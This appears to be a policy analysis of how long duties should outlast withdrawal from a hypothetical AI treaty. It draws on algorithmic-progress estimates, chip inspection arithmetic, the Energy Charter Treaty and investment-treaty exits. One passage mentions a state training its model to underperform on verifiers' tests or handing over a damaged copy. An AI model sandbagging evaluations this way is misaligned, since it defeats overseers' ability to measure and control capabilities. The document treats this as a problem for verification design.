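Both values of g have support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated g at about 3 a year from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, after dividing out cheaper hardware and looking only at open models to limit the effect of competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects two other well-known figures close to that. Epoch AI once estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months, which makes g about 2.8, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI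 Benchmarks* (2025) found rates higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. Published results ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho settled on about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The rate is hard to measure because developers rarely disclose their training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and most studies leave out much of the training that now follows the main run. Ho also finds the high figures odd. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

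The highest figure may be the most relevant, because it measures the kind of catching up that would make a survival clause obsolete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute behind the draft agreement, looks only at models that reached a known capability with less compute than any model before them. Its weighted average is a factor of about 60 a year, but the author chose the weights subjectively.

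| Yearly progress | Basis | R = 100 | R = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 6.6 years | 15.6 years |
| g = 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 years | 9.8 years |
| g = 10 | Ho's best guess | 2.0 years | 4.7 years |
| g = 50 | High end of Ho's range | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| g = 60 | MIRI, for catching up | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |

The last column describes Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 50,000 times the lower threshold. A clause could cover such a model if the state trained it further while a member. Because the formula uses logarithms, the result rises slowly with R, and a model with 500 times the compute lasts only a little over twice as long.

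The formula can err in both directions. Some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. Ho cites an experiment in which the Transformer, a modern design, beat an older one by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Developers confined to runs below 10^22 FLOP may therefore progress more slowly than estimates from the largest models suggest, in which case the limits would stay useful for longer.

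Distillation shortens the period. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If developers could repeat that with a covered model, R would fall from 100 to 3, and ordinary progress at g = 3 would close the remaining gap in one year. Developers would need access to the covered model's outputs, which is another reason to restrict its release. Some estimates of g already include distilled models, so drafters should not count the saving twice.

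The period starts when the state trains the model, because progress erodes the model's advantage from then on. Heron, the imaginary model, was finished in June 2029 with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, 80 times the lower threshold. At g = 3, unrestricted developers catch up four years later, in June 2033, three years after Heron's owner left the agreement. At g = 10, they catch up in the spring of 2031, less than a year after the exit.

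A state that withdraws can catch up sooner by training its own model, since the thresholds no longer bind it. By mid-2030, a state with only 16 H100s whose engineers knew the latest methods could train a model equal to Heron in about 16 months at g = 3 and under five months at g = 10, instead of four years. Limits on Heron would therefore delay even a state with so few chips by less than a year and a half.

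### Why better algorithms make old chips matter more

Algorithmic progress shortens the useful life of a limit on models, but it has the opposite effect on chips. The same hardware achieves more each year. Researchers call the product of training compute and efficiency gains effective compute, and for the listed chips it grows by

s × g^t.

If 90% of the listed chips survive three years (s = 0.9) and the effective work each chip can do triples every year (g = 3), the surviving chips can do about 24 times as much effective work as the full list could at exit. A model that 10,000 H100s trained in three days at exit could then be matched by the remaining 9,000 in about three hours. At g = 10, the surviving chips can do 900 times as much effective work.

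This makes a small diversion of chips more serious. The number of H100s that could match a 10^24 FLOP model within a month falls from about 1,000 at exit to 37 after three years at g = 3. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 37 chips from a site of 10,000, inspectors would have to check about 800 serial numbers, compared with 29 for a loss of 1,000. The draft clause meanwhile cuts their visits from 24 a year to six. Falling visit quotas make sense while the main danger is a large, sudden training run in the first months, but less sense if the members fear any model above a fixed level of capability. In that case, the clause should allow larger samples at each visit as time passes.

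Whether dilution or better algorithms should decide the length of inspections depends mainly on how many new chips the state can get. Better algorithms improve listed and unlisted chips alike, so they do not change the listed share, s / k^t. A state that has 10,000 H100s and doubles its stock each year (k = 2) acquires its first 1,000 unlisted chips in about seven weeks. It can then do a forbidden run on those chips alone, out of the inspectors' sight, so it hardly matters that better algorithms make the old chips more powerful. Inspectors can still limit the size of a hidden run for a couple of years.

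A state with a k close to 1 has almost nothing to train on except chips that inspectors can count. Better algorithms make those chips more capable, so inspecting them becomes more valuable each year until the hardware fails. Dilution is negligible for this state, and progress in algorithms is a reason to make the duties last as long as the chips physically work.

How long the duties should last also depends on the kind of danger. If members worry that the leaving state will overtake them, they should compare its capacity with their own. When everyone has the same algorithms and the members keep buying chips, 10,000 old H100s become steadily less threatening. If members worry that a model could help someone design a pathogen, their own progress is much less reassuring, because the same old chips will eventually be enough to train such a model, however far ahead the members are.

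### If AI speeds up AI research

All these periods shorten if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

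The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and its estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

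Because progress compounds, doubling its pace fits two years' gains into one and raises g from 3 to 3² = 9, rather than to 6. The speedup in algorithms is probably larger still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capabilities grow through both algorithms and training compute. If growth in compute has not sped up, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration, which on reasonable assumptions means they are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

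For a model with R = 100, dividing the earlier results by 2.5 to 3 shortens 4.2 years to 1.4 to 1.7 years, and 2 years to eight to ten months. If the overall acceleration is only 1.4-fold, the same reasoning implies that algorithms improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which shortens the 4.2 years to about 2.5 years.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Then on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

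These statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can contribute a great deal to one model without speeding up model development as a whole, and its effect can differ between companies. The interview also came after the report, in a year when a few weeks made a difference. It would still be unwise to treat the October finding as a reason to expect slow progress. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of automated workers could slow progress later.

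One company's private methods also do not help others immediately. If Anthropic's algorithms improve 20-fold in a year and nobody outside learns how, a withdrawing state progresses no faster than before until the methods leak or its own researchers find them. In cyber security, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That gap is a reasonable estimate of how long a lead lasts when developers may train and publish freely.

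The draft agreement's restrictions on research would probably widen it. If they held g to 1.5, a model with R = 100 would stay out of reach for more than 11 years. So its useful life could range from under a year to over a decade, and negotiators have to write the clause well before anyone knows how long that will be.

### Fixed periods, events and reviews

A fixed period, like the thirteen years of INF inspections, ends on a known date, so neither side has to persuade a tribunal that the duty should end. But if negotiators set the period from the value of g in 2026, it could be several times too long or too short by the time a state leaves. If it is too short, the duty lapses while the object is still dangerous. If it is too long, the state remains bound by a duty that no longer helps anyone, and that prospect may prompt a government to leave earlier than it otherwise would.

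The alternative is to end each duty when the thing it covers stops mattering. The duty to show a chip to inspectors, for example, ends when verifiers certify the chip's destruction. This is a simple case because destruction is easy to observe and the state can destroy the chip whenever it likes. Nuclear safeguards have long worked in a similar way, since the older rules release material once a state has used it up.

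Deciding whether others have surpassed a model is much harder, because a model can be ahead on one ability and behind on another. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A clause that ended the duties on a model once another had a higher general score could exempt a model that was still the best in the world at the ability the members feared. The clause should compare models on each dangerous ability separately.

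The tests will also become less useful over time. Models get better at popular benchmarks without becoming equally good at real work, and a test cannot rank models that all score nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly addresses this with a statistical method that puts models on one scale even if they were never given the same tests. Verifiers could use it to compare a model from 2029 with one from 2033.

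A former member would have an incentive to make its model look weak. It could hand over a damaged copy or train the model to underperform on the tests. This is less of a problem if the verifiers kept a copy from before the state withdrew. The model should be compared with models that anyone can lawfully obtain. If a secret military model counted, the state could demand to be released from the limits based on evidence that nobody else could examine.

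Periodic review would let the parties adjust the duty to new estimates of k and g, but after withdrawal they no longer want the same thing. A former member will refuse any extension that needs its agreement. If the remaining members can extend the duty alone, it has no reliable end, and no cautious government would accept that when joining. A review that can only shorten the duty avoids both problems and would also give the former member a reason to keep talking to the verifiers.

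A clause could combine a fixed limit with early endings:

1. The duty to admit inspectors ends three years after withdrawal takes effect, and earlier for any chip whose destruction the verifiers certify.
2. If the listed chips still provide more than a quarter of the state's computing capacity after three years, the duty continues until they do not, for at most four more years.
3. The limits on a covered model end four years after the state finished training it, or earlier if the verifiers find that a lawfully available model equals it on every ability listed in the annex.
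4. The parties shall review these periods every year and may shorten them.

Under the second rule, a state whose capacity doubled each year would be free after three years, when its listed chips made up 11 per cent of the total. With a k of 1.1, it would remain bound for the full seven years, close to the age at which cloud companies have retired their oldest chips. The state would have to prove its total by showing the verifiers its new chips. If it kept them secret, inspections of the old ones would continue, and either outcome would give the other members useful information.

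Governments without chip factories would object, and their objection would be partly fair. The rule binds them longest because they have the fewest chips, while a chipmaking power is released after three years because it has built more of the chips the agreement was meant to control. Goldschmidt's warning about double standards in nuclear safeguards applies here. Drafters could instead set the same five years for everyone, though visits to the chipmaking states would then be nearly useless for two years or more. That might be an acceptable tradeoff if it gets importers to sign.

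The four years in the third rule come from R = 100 and g = 3, so they are near the long end of what current estimates support. If progress is faster, the early ending should release the model in time. There is no matching safeguard for slower progress, because extending the limits automatically would mean a state could not know how long it might remain bound.

### Why records can last longest

Neither k nor g reduces what a training record can prove. What matters is how long it takes for someone to ask for it.

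Suppose a hidden breach has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light in any given year. That figure is a guess, but it illustrates why a short retention period is inadequate. The chance that the breach comes to light within T years is 1 − 0.9^T, which is 27 per cent for three years and 65 per cent for ten. A state that could delete its logs after three years would therefore have a 73 per cent chance of destroying them before anyone knew what to look for.

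Records also have to outlast the duties they help to enforce, such as the limits on covered models. If a state finishes a model on its last day as a member, the limits on that model run for four years after the exit. A dispute that begins on the last day of those four years could take another 28 months under the *Vienna Convention* procedure. Records therefore have to last at least six years and four months after the exit, even with no time allowed for anyone to discover the breach. Ten years, the period that the EU's AI Act sets for technical documentation, would leave more than three and a half years to discover it.

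Keeping the files for so long is cheap. Replacing every disk once, after five years, would double the cost of storing Heron's records to about $90,000, which is still less than a tenth of the cost of renting the chips for the run.

Some of the state's reasons for refusing to open the files disappear over time. At g = 3, developers in 2033 would need only 1/81 of the compute that Heron's methods required in 2029, so a rival that read the old training code would learn little it could use. The algorithmic progress that makes a limit on a model less effective also makes the model's records less sensitive. This does not apply to personal data in the training set, or to logs that reveal what a military site was doing.

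A permanent duty would be harder to justify because witnesses die, companies merge, and each year fewer engineers can explain what a log entry meant. Within ten years, someone may find a way to forge the hashes or break the encryption that protects the deposits. The clause should let the verifiers and the state reseal the deposits with newer methods while the old methods are still secure.

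## The Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year clause

The longest surviving duty suggested so far lasts ten years. The Energy Charter Treaty binds former members for twenty years, and enough governments have left to show how such a clause works in practice. The 1994 treaty covers trade, transit and investment in energy, and was meant to encourage companies to build power stations, pipelines and mines abroad. Those assets last for decades, so investors would have gained little from a promise that the host government could cancel at a year's notice.

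### What Article 47(3) protects

A state leaves the treaty one year after giving notice. Under Article 47(3), all investments covered on the day it leaves stay protected for another 20 years, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notifications of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty*.

Spain, for example, left on 17 April 2025. If a Japanese company bought a Spanish wind farm in 2020 and Spain seized it in 2040, the company could still claim compensation under the treaty, but a company that bought the farm in May 2025 could not. Someone who invests during the notice year still gets the full 20 years, because the cut-off is the day the withdrawal takes effect. The clause also covers the departing country's own investors, so when Italy left, Italian investors in other member countries kept their protection, as Wolters Kluwer's *What's New with the Energy Charter Treaty?*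 explains.

A host state must treat covered investors fairly, keep specific commitments it has made to them, and compensate them if it expropriates their property. An investor who believes the state has broken one of these promises can take it to arbitration without asking its own government. This right to arbitration also lasts for the 20 years, according to *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause* (Schaugg and Nikièma, 2024).

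In December 2024 the treaty's members adopted amendments that give governments more room to regulate for climate reasons, but former members stay under the earlier version for their 20 years, according to Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026). An AI agreement would face this problem much sooner. If its members revised their inspection methods every year, a state that left could insist on the methods in force on its last day, unless the survival clause let the verifiers update them.

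### Who has left

Italy gave notice on the last day of 2014. No other full member followed until December 2022, after years of slow negotiations over reform.

| Member | Notice | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 31 December 2014 | 1 January 2016 |
| France | 7 December 2022 | 8 December 2023 |
| Germany | 19 December 2022 | 20 December 2023 |
| Poland | 28 December 2022 | 29 December 2023 |
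| Luxembourg | 16 June 2023 | 17 June 2024 |
| Slovenia | 13 October 2023 | 14 October 2024 |
| Portugal | 1 February 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
| Spain | 16 April 2024 | 17 April 2025 |
| European Union, Euratom, Netherlands | 27 June 2024 | 28 June 2025 |
| Denmark | 3 September 2024 | 4 September 2025 |
| Lithuania | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2026 |
| Iceland | 16 March 2026 | 17 March 2027 |
| Ireland | 27 April 2026 | April 2027 |
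| Romania | 22 May 2026 | 23 May 2027 |
| Bulgaria | 25 August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Moldova | 29 September 2026 | September 2027 |
| Sweden | 6 October 2026 | October 2027 |

The dates up to Denmark's come mostly from the Dutch government's official treaty record, *The Energy Charter Treaty*. The later notices come from the Energy Charter Secretariat. The EU's date appears in a letter from the Portuguese foreign ministry, which kept the treaty's records at the time (Galvão Teles (2024), *Energy Charter Treaty*). Britain announced its departure in February 2024 and is now only an observer, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Members and Observers to the Energy Charter Conference*.

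By early December 2026, 12 of the 51 states that had ever been full members had left the treaty, and six more had given notice of withdrawal. Fifteen of these 18 states belong to the EU.

### What governments said about the clause

The governments mostly cited climate policy as their reason for leaving. Iceland cited its goal of climate neutrality, according to *Climate Commitments Drive Iceland’s Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) by IISD, a research institute that campaigns against the clause. Romania called the treaty's protection of fossil fuels "increasingly outdated", according to *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) by CAN Europe, a network of climate campaigners.

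When officials discussed the clause, they treated it as a remaining risk that agreements between governments could reduce. In June 2023 Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, recommended that Britain reconsider its membership and noted that deals with other leaving states could limit the clause's effects. On 26 June 2024, the day before the EU gave notice, the EU and 26 of its members signed a declaration that the treaty gave investors from one EU state no right to arbitrate against another, and that the clause could not preserve such a right.

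Italy's reason for leaving is less clear. Investors had begun to bring claims over its cuts to solar subsidies, but Wolters Kluwer considers it unlikely that Italy left because of them, since the clause allowed those claims to continue after withdrawal.

These statements come from governments that left. A government that decided against leaving because of Article 47(3) would have had little reason to say so publicly.

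### Claims against former members

Italy has been out for longest and has faced the most claims since leaving. UNCTAD's *Italy*, a case list from the UN's trade and development body, dates six claims under the treaty to before Italy's exit and eight to 2016 or later. ArcelorMittal added a ninth in 2025. Chambers and Partners' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025) gives more recent outcomes for most of them:

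| Claimant | Year | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunReserve | 2016 | Solar subsidies | Dismissed |
| ESPF | 2016 | Solar subsidies | Won €16 million, upheld in 2023 |
| VC Holding | 2016 | Solar subsidies | Pending in October 2025 |
| Rockhopper | 2017 | Offshore oil | Won €190.7 million, annulled in 2025, filed again |
| Veolia | 2018 | Concession or contract | Pending in October 2025 |
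| Hamburg Commercial Bank | 2020 | Seized wind farm | Dismissed |
| Encavis | 2020 | Solar subsidies | Dismissed |
| Suntech | 2023 | Renewable energy | Pending in October 2025 |
| ArcelorMittal | 2025 | Steelworks | Pending in March 2026 |

The solar claims mainly concern cuts Italy made while it was still a member, so Italy might have been liable for them even without a survival clause. Investors could have found it harder to bring a case, though. Rockhopper's claim is a better test of the clause because it challenged a decision that came after Italy had left.

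Rockhopper, a British oil company, bought the rights to the Ombrina Mare field in the Adriatic in August 2014 for about €36 million, according to the case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*. Four months later, Italy gave notice that it was withdrawing from the treaty. It then restored a ban on drilling near the coast, and in February 2016, a month after its withdrawal took effect, it refused the company permission to produce oil. In August 2022 a tribunal ruled that this was an unlawful expropriation and awarded Rockhopper more than five times what it had paid for the rights.

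A committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. Rockhopper was due to receive €31 million from its insurance against annulment, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). The company filed its claim again, and a second tribunal is now in place. The clause therefore did limit what Italy could do without owing compensation after it left the treaty, but a decade after the refusal there is still no final ruling. The first award took six and a half years, more than twice the length of the three-year inspection duty proposed for AI data centres.

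Other former members have faced fewer claims. Dupré and Kpenou (2025), in *Recent fossil fuel arbitration claims based on the ECT*, list 24 known claims from April 2022 to the end of 2024, 20 of them against EU states or the EU itself. Going by the withdrawal dates above, only two came after the respondent had left: Suntech's against Italy and one by Mondi, a British-based investor, against Poland. Investors brought four more against Germany, Spain and the Netherlands during their notice years. These numbers are small, but only six states had left by the end of 2024, and five of those had been out for little more than a year at most. Investors also have 20 years to sue, so they have no need to hurry.

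Counting claims can also understate the clause's influence. Dupré and Kpenou argue that the threat of a claim leads governments to weaken or delay climate policies, an effect that would not appear in a list of cases.

Aceris Law concluded in March 2026 that withdrawals had not significantly reduced states' exposure to arbitration. EU governments have another defence, based on a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the treaty's arbitration article does not cover disputes between an EU state and an investor from another EU state. Many tribunals have heard such cases anyway. In July 2026 a tribunal rejected all of Slovenia's jurisdictional objections to claims by Ascent, a British company, and a related company from Malta, which is also in the EU. The tribunal then dismissed the claims themselves and ordered the investors to pay €3 million towards Slovenia's costs, according to Ascent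 Resources' *ICSID Tribunal issues Final Award*. Ascent had filed in 2022, before Slovenia gave notice of withdrawal, so its case did not depend on the survival clause.

In February 2026 the EU and all its members except Hungary signed an agreement that Article 47(3) has no legal effect among them. The text is in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025). According to the Dutch government's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), it entered into force on 25 June 2026 and by early September bound Sweden, Germany, France and Bulgaria. The agreement does not affect the rights of investors from other countries, such as Britain and Switzerland.

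### Why the clause did not prevent these exits

The twenty-year clause gives a government worried about claims little reason to stay in the treaty. A member that stays is exposed to claims over both old and new investments for as long as it remains, while one that leaves is exposed only over investments made before it left, and only for 20 years. The clause reduces the benefit of leaving but, in most cases, doesn't make leaving worse than staying. It also makes leaving easier to defend at home, because the country's own companies keep their protection abroad.

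The reformed treaty is a partial exception. It would end protection for older fossil fuel investments in the EU by the end of 2040 at the latest, whereas the twenty-year clause can protect investments that were there on the day the EU left until June 2045. A government that wanted this protection to end sooner could have done better by staying and accepting the reform, but several left anyway, some before the reform was final.

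The exits therefore show that a long survival clause cannot stop a large group of members from leaving once they have decided to, though the clause may still have kept some members in. Thirty-three states have not given notice, and their reasons probably differ. Croatia and Slovakia ratified the reformed treaty in 2026, so they presumably see some value in it. Others may want to attract investment, or may have decided that leaving was not worth the trouble if the old claims would continue. Separating these motives would require comparing treaties with longer and shorter clauses, because every member of this treaty faces the same 20 years.

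Inspections that continued after withdrawal would probably do similarly little to keep members in an AI agreement, because a government that left to train a forbidden model could still train it while inspectors kept visiting.

### What an AI agreement would lack

The clause remains effective after a state withdraws largely because private companies can bring claims under it. In September 2024 a Belgian subsidiary of ExxonMobil brought a claim against the Netherlands over the closure of the Groningen gas field. Three months earlier, the Belgian and Dutch governments had signed the declaration stating that such claims had no legal basis. The company went ahead because it had money at stake and did not need either government's permission.

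Nobody would be in that position if a former member of an AI agreement turned inspectors away. The harm would be a higher risk to every other country, and no company could show a loss on its accounts. Only governments or the verifiers could complain, and governments might drop the matter in return for a trade deal or because they needed the former member's help elsewhere.

Investors can also try to enforce awards against a state's property in other countries. ESPF is trying to enforce its €16 million award against Italy in Switzerland and the United States. In September 2026, a judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay more than €106 million to Blasket Renewable Investments, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. A Japanese company originally brought that case. Such awards can evidently pass to a new owner, so the original investor doesn't have to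 wait for the state to pay.

Even under this system, investors often don't get paid. Italy is contesting ESPF's award, and EU state aid rules can bar a member state from paying an investor from another EU country. Swedish judges set aside two earlier awards against Italy because the disputes were between EU parties. If private creditors with expensive lawyers struggle to collect from Italy and Spain, an AI agreement's verifiers could expect little from a court order against the United States or China.

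Money is also a poor substitute for an inspection. Rockhopper wanted compensation, and its first tribunal could award that without making Italy allow drilling. The other members of an AI agreement would want to know what was happening inside a data centre, and receiving damages would not give them that information. At the 2025 price used earlier, the annulled Rockhopper award would have been enough to buy about 6,000 H100s. A government determined to train in secret might treat a sum of that size as part of the cost.

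Schaugg and Nikièma argue that former and current members of the Energy Charter Treaty can cancel the twenty-year clause among themselves, because each state owes its duties separately to each of the others. Some scholars dispute this. Schaugg and Nikièma contrast the treaty with disarmament treaties, whose duties are interdependent. An agreement limiting AI would resemble a disarmament treaty in this respect, since two countries that excused each other from inspections would increase the danger to everyone else. The remaining members would therefore have a good argument that no small group could cancel the surviving duties by a private deal.

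Drafters could imitate some of the financial pressure by requiring each member to deposit money in a third country when it joins. A former member would forfeit a fixed part of the deposit for each visit it refused, and no one would have to prove a loss or search for assets. With a deposit of $500 million and the 42 visits in the draft inspection clause, each refusal would cost about $12 million. That might influence a small state that hoped to get its money back, but it would be a minor expense for a government already spending billions on data centres.

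## Bilateral investment treaties: do longer clauses prevent exit?

Unlike the Energy Charter Treaty, bilateral investment treaties allow a comparison between longer and shorter survival clauses. In each treaty, two governments promise to protect one another's investors, and the length of the survival clause varies from treaty to treaty. If long clauses deter exit, governments should leave treaties with long clauses less often than those with short ones. *Strategized Exit* (Wu 2024), a working paper from the University of California, Santa Barbara, appears to find the opposite, but the study has serious weaknesses and may not measure deterrence.

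### How many treaties exist and how many have ended

Governments had concluded 3,369 international investment agreements by the end of 2025, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026*. Of these, 2,865 were bilateral investment treaties, and the rest were broader economic agreements that also cover investment. At least 2,661 of the 3,369 agreements were in force. In July 2026 UNCTAD's *International Investment Agreements Navigator*, a public database, listed 2,235 bilateral treaties in force.

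Most survival clauses in bilateral investment treaties last 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. Wu found only three exceptions in a sample of 473 treaties, at 7, 8 and 12 years. Ten years is the most common length, and ten-year clauses spread quickly in the 1990s, when states concluded more than half of all these treaties. A few treaties have no survival clause, and some protect an existing investment for as long as it lasts.

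A survival clause takes effect automatically only when one government leaves the treaty unilaterally. If two governments end a treaty together, they can agree to cancel its survival clause. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment (2024) lists this as its first option for governments that want to leave or reform their investment treaties.

Terminations were rare until the 2010s. In 2017 they outnumbered new agreements for the first time, with at least 22 taking effect while governments concluded 18 new agreements (Third World Network 2018, using UNCTAD figures). India accounted for 17 of the 22. At least 600 agreements had ended by the end of 2025, but the pace had slowed sharply. UNCTAD counted four terminations in 2024 (UNCTAD 2025) and nine in 2025 (UNCTAD 2026). Of those nine, governments replaced three with new agreements, ended three unilaterally, ended two by consent and let one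 expire.

Unilateral exits are a small part of the total, and a few governments made most of them. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations of bilateral treaties between 1995 and 2021. India ended 75, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21, together 69 per cent of these terminations. The survival clauses in existing treaties stayed the same throughout, so their length cannot explain why exits rose sharply in some years and almost stopped in others.

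### Leaving in order to renegotiate

Some governments have ended a treaty and then signed a new one with the same partner. Wu gives the example of Indonesia and Singapore in a second version of the paper, dated February 2024. Indonesia announced in May 2015 that it would not renew its treaty with Singapore, its largest foreign investor at the time. The treaty ended on 20 June 2016, and its survival clause protected existing Singaporean investments until 20 June 2026. An Indonesian official said that partners who wanted the protection to continue would have to negotiate a new treaty. The two governments signed one in 2018, when the old treaty's survival clause still had about eight years to run.

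India acted on a larger scale, ending treaties with many partners within a short time. It published a new model treaty in the same period and asked those partners to renegotiate based on it.

Wu argues that such exits are bargaining moves. When a country that receives investment ends a treaty, new investors from the partner country have to invest without treaty protection or go elsewhere. This gives their government a reason to negotiate a new treaty quickly, and the country that left can ask for better terms. On this view, a unilateral termination is only a partial exit, which a government can use as a threat without driving out existing investors.

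The January version of the paper adds that a longer survival clause makes the threat stronger, because it determines how long the lack of protection will last. This is hard to accept, because new investors lose their protection on the day the treaty ends, whether the clause lasts five years or twenty, and regain it only when a new treaty takes effect. The February version concedes this. A longer clause mainly helps existing investors, which should make their government less anxious to negotiate. When Indonesia left, Singapore's trade ministry reassured companies that their existing investments had ten more years of protection.

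The two versions therefore suggest different predictions. If pressure from new investors drives renegotiation, the clause's length should make little difference, but if existing investors also matter, a short clause should be more threatening than a long one. The February version gives no clear answer. Its abstract links the bargaining strategy to clauses that pose a longer-term threat, but its introduction reports that a better reputation has the strongest effect on exit when the clause is short.

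In *Terminating to Renegotiate?*, Huikuri (2024) studied Ecuador and Indonesia, partly through interviews with senior policymakers, and found that governments were unlikely to leave treaties only to force new talks. Exit became attractive when its political benefits at home made up for the damage to the country's reputation abroad. New negotiations sometimes followed, but more as a side benefit than as the main aim.

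On Indonesia, the interview evidence seems better than Wu's, which comes largely from officials' public statements. A government that has just ended a treaty with its largest investor will say it wants a new one, whatever its real motive for ending the old one, because it does not want the investment to stop. Policymakers may also misremember their reasons in interviews or make them sound better, but interviews can at least reveal motives that officials would leave out of a press statement.

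A member of an AI agreement could also use withdrawal to bargain, for example by giving notice and offering to return if the others raised the compute threshold. Inspections that continued after withdrawal would help the other members judge whether the state was only bargaining. If it was, it could keep its chips on ordinary work and let inspectors confirm this. If the inspectors found a large training run under way, the other members would know that the state was no longer just bargaining.

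### What Wu's regression found

The January paper covers 473 treaties involving 112 countries over 50 years. One side ended 160 of them unilaterally. Wu used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor, and counted treaties with no survival clause as having a length of zero. These are the results for clause length:

| Model | What the model adds | Coefficient per extra year of clause (standard error) | Observations |
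|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic economic controls and past claims | 0.087 (0.044) | 212 |
| 2 | Interaction between clause length and economic growth | 0.185 (0.078) | 212 |
| 3 | Moves towards democracy | 0.192 (0.080) | 207 |
| 4 | Government stability | 0.175 (0.079) | 189 |
| 5 | Whether both countries are in the EU | 0.188 (0.103) | 189 |

A coefficient of 0.087 means that each extra year multiplies the odds of a unilateral ending by e^0.087, or about 1.09. Ten extra years would multiply them by about 2.4. The uncertainty is large, with the first model's 95 per cent confidence interval running from almost no effect to a 19 per cent increase in the odds per year.

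The other coefficients are about twice as large, but they apply only to a country with zero economic growth, because those models include an interaction between clause length and growth. For a country growing at 4 per cent a year, the second model gives 0.185 − 4 × 0.021 = 0.101, which is close to the first model's result. The coefficient in the fifth model is also not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

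Wu's second hypothesis is that clause length matters most when the economy of the country receiving the investment is weak. The interaction terms are in the predicted direction, but none is statistically significant, even at the 10 per cent level. The paper nevertheless reports support for the hypothesis. These data do not confirm it, although a larger sample might.

The percentages in the text also don't match the table. According to the text, each extra year raises the odds of unilateral termination by 2.25 per cent in the second model and 2.5 per cent in the fourth. The coefficients in the table imply increases of about 20 and 19 per cent for a country with no growth. The figures in the text are probably changes in probability, in percentage points, mislabelled as changes in odds. If so, the regression itself is unaffected, but anyone quoting the paper could easily misstate the size of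 the effect.

### Why the result may say nothing about deterrence

The most serious problem is the regression's outcome variable. Wu scores a treaty 1 if one side ended it unilaterally and 0 for "other ways of changing treaty status", such as ending it by consent or replacing it. The regression therefore seems to compare ways of ending a treaty and to leave out treaties that nobody ended.

The number of observations supports this reading. Wu describes a dataset with one observation for each treaty in each year. If the 473 treaties had lasted an average of only ten years, the dataset would have nearly 5,000 observations, but the regressions use at most 212. Missing data could explain some of that gap but probably not all of it. The February version also states its hypothesis as a choice between unilateral termination and "replacement or mutual termination".

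An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 100 treaties have five-year survival clauses and another 100 have twenty-year clauses, and that after some years they stand as follows:

| | Five-year clause | Twenty-year clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ended by one side | 10 | 7 |
| Ended by consent or replaced | 20 | 4 |
| Still in force | 70 | 89 |
| Unilateral share of all endings | 33% | 64% |

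In this example, the long clause is associated with fewer unilateral exits, 7 instead of 10. But in a regression limited to treaties that had ended, long clauses would be associated with a larger share of unilateral endings. The coefficient would be about 0.084 per year, almost the same as Wu's 0.087. Wu's result is therefore compatible with long clauses deterring exit, encouraging it, or having no effect on it.

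The result could also arise without any bargaining strategy. When a dissatisfied government asks its partner to end a treaty by consent, the partner compares that offer with what will happen if it refuses. Under a twenty-year clause, it can refuse with little risk to its existing investors, who keep their protection for twenty years even if the other side withdraws. A five-year clause gives the partner more reason to agree to a replacement treaty. Long clauses would then lead to more unilateral terminations because partners more often refuse to end or replace the treaty by agreement.

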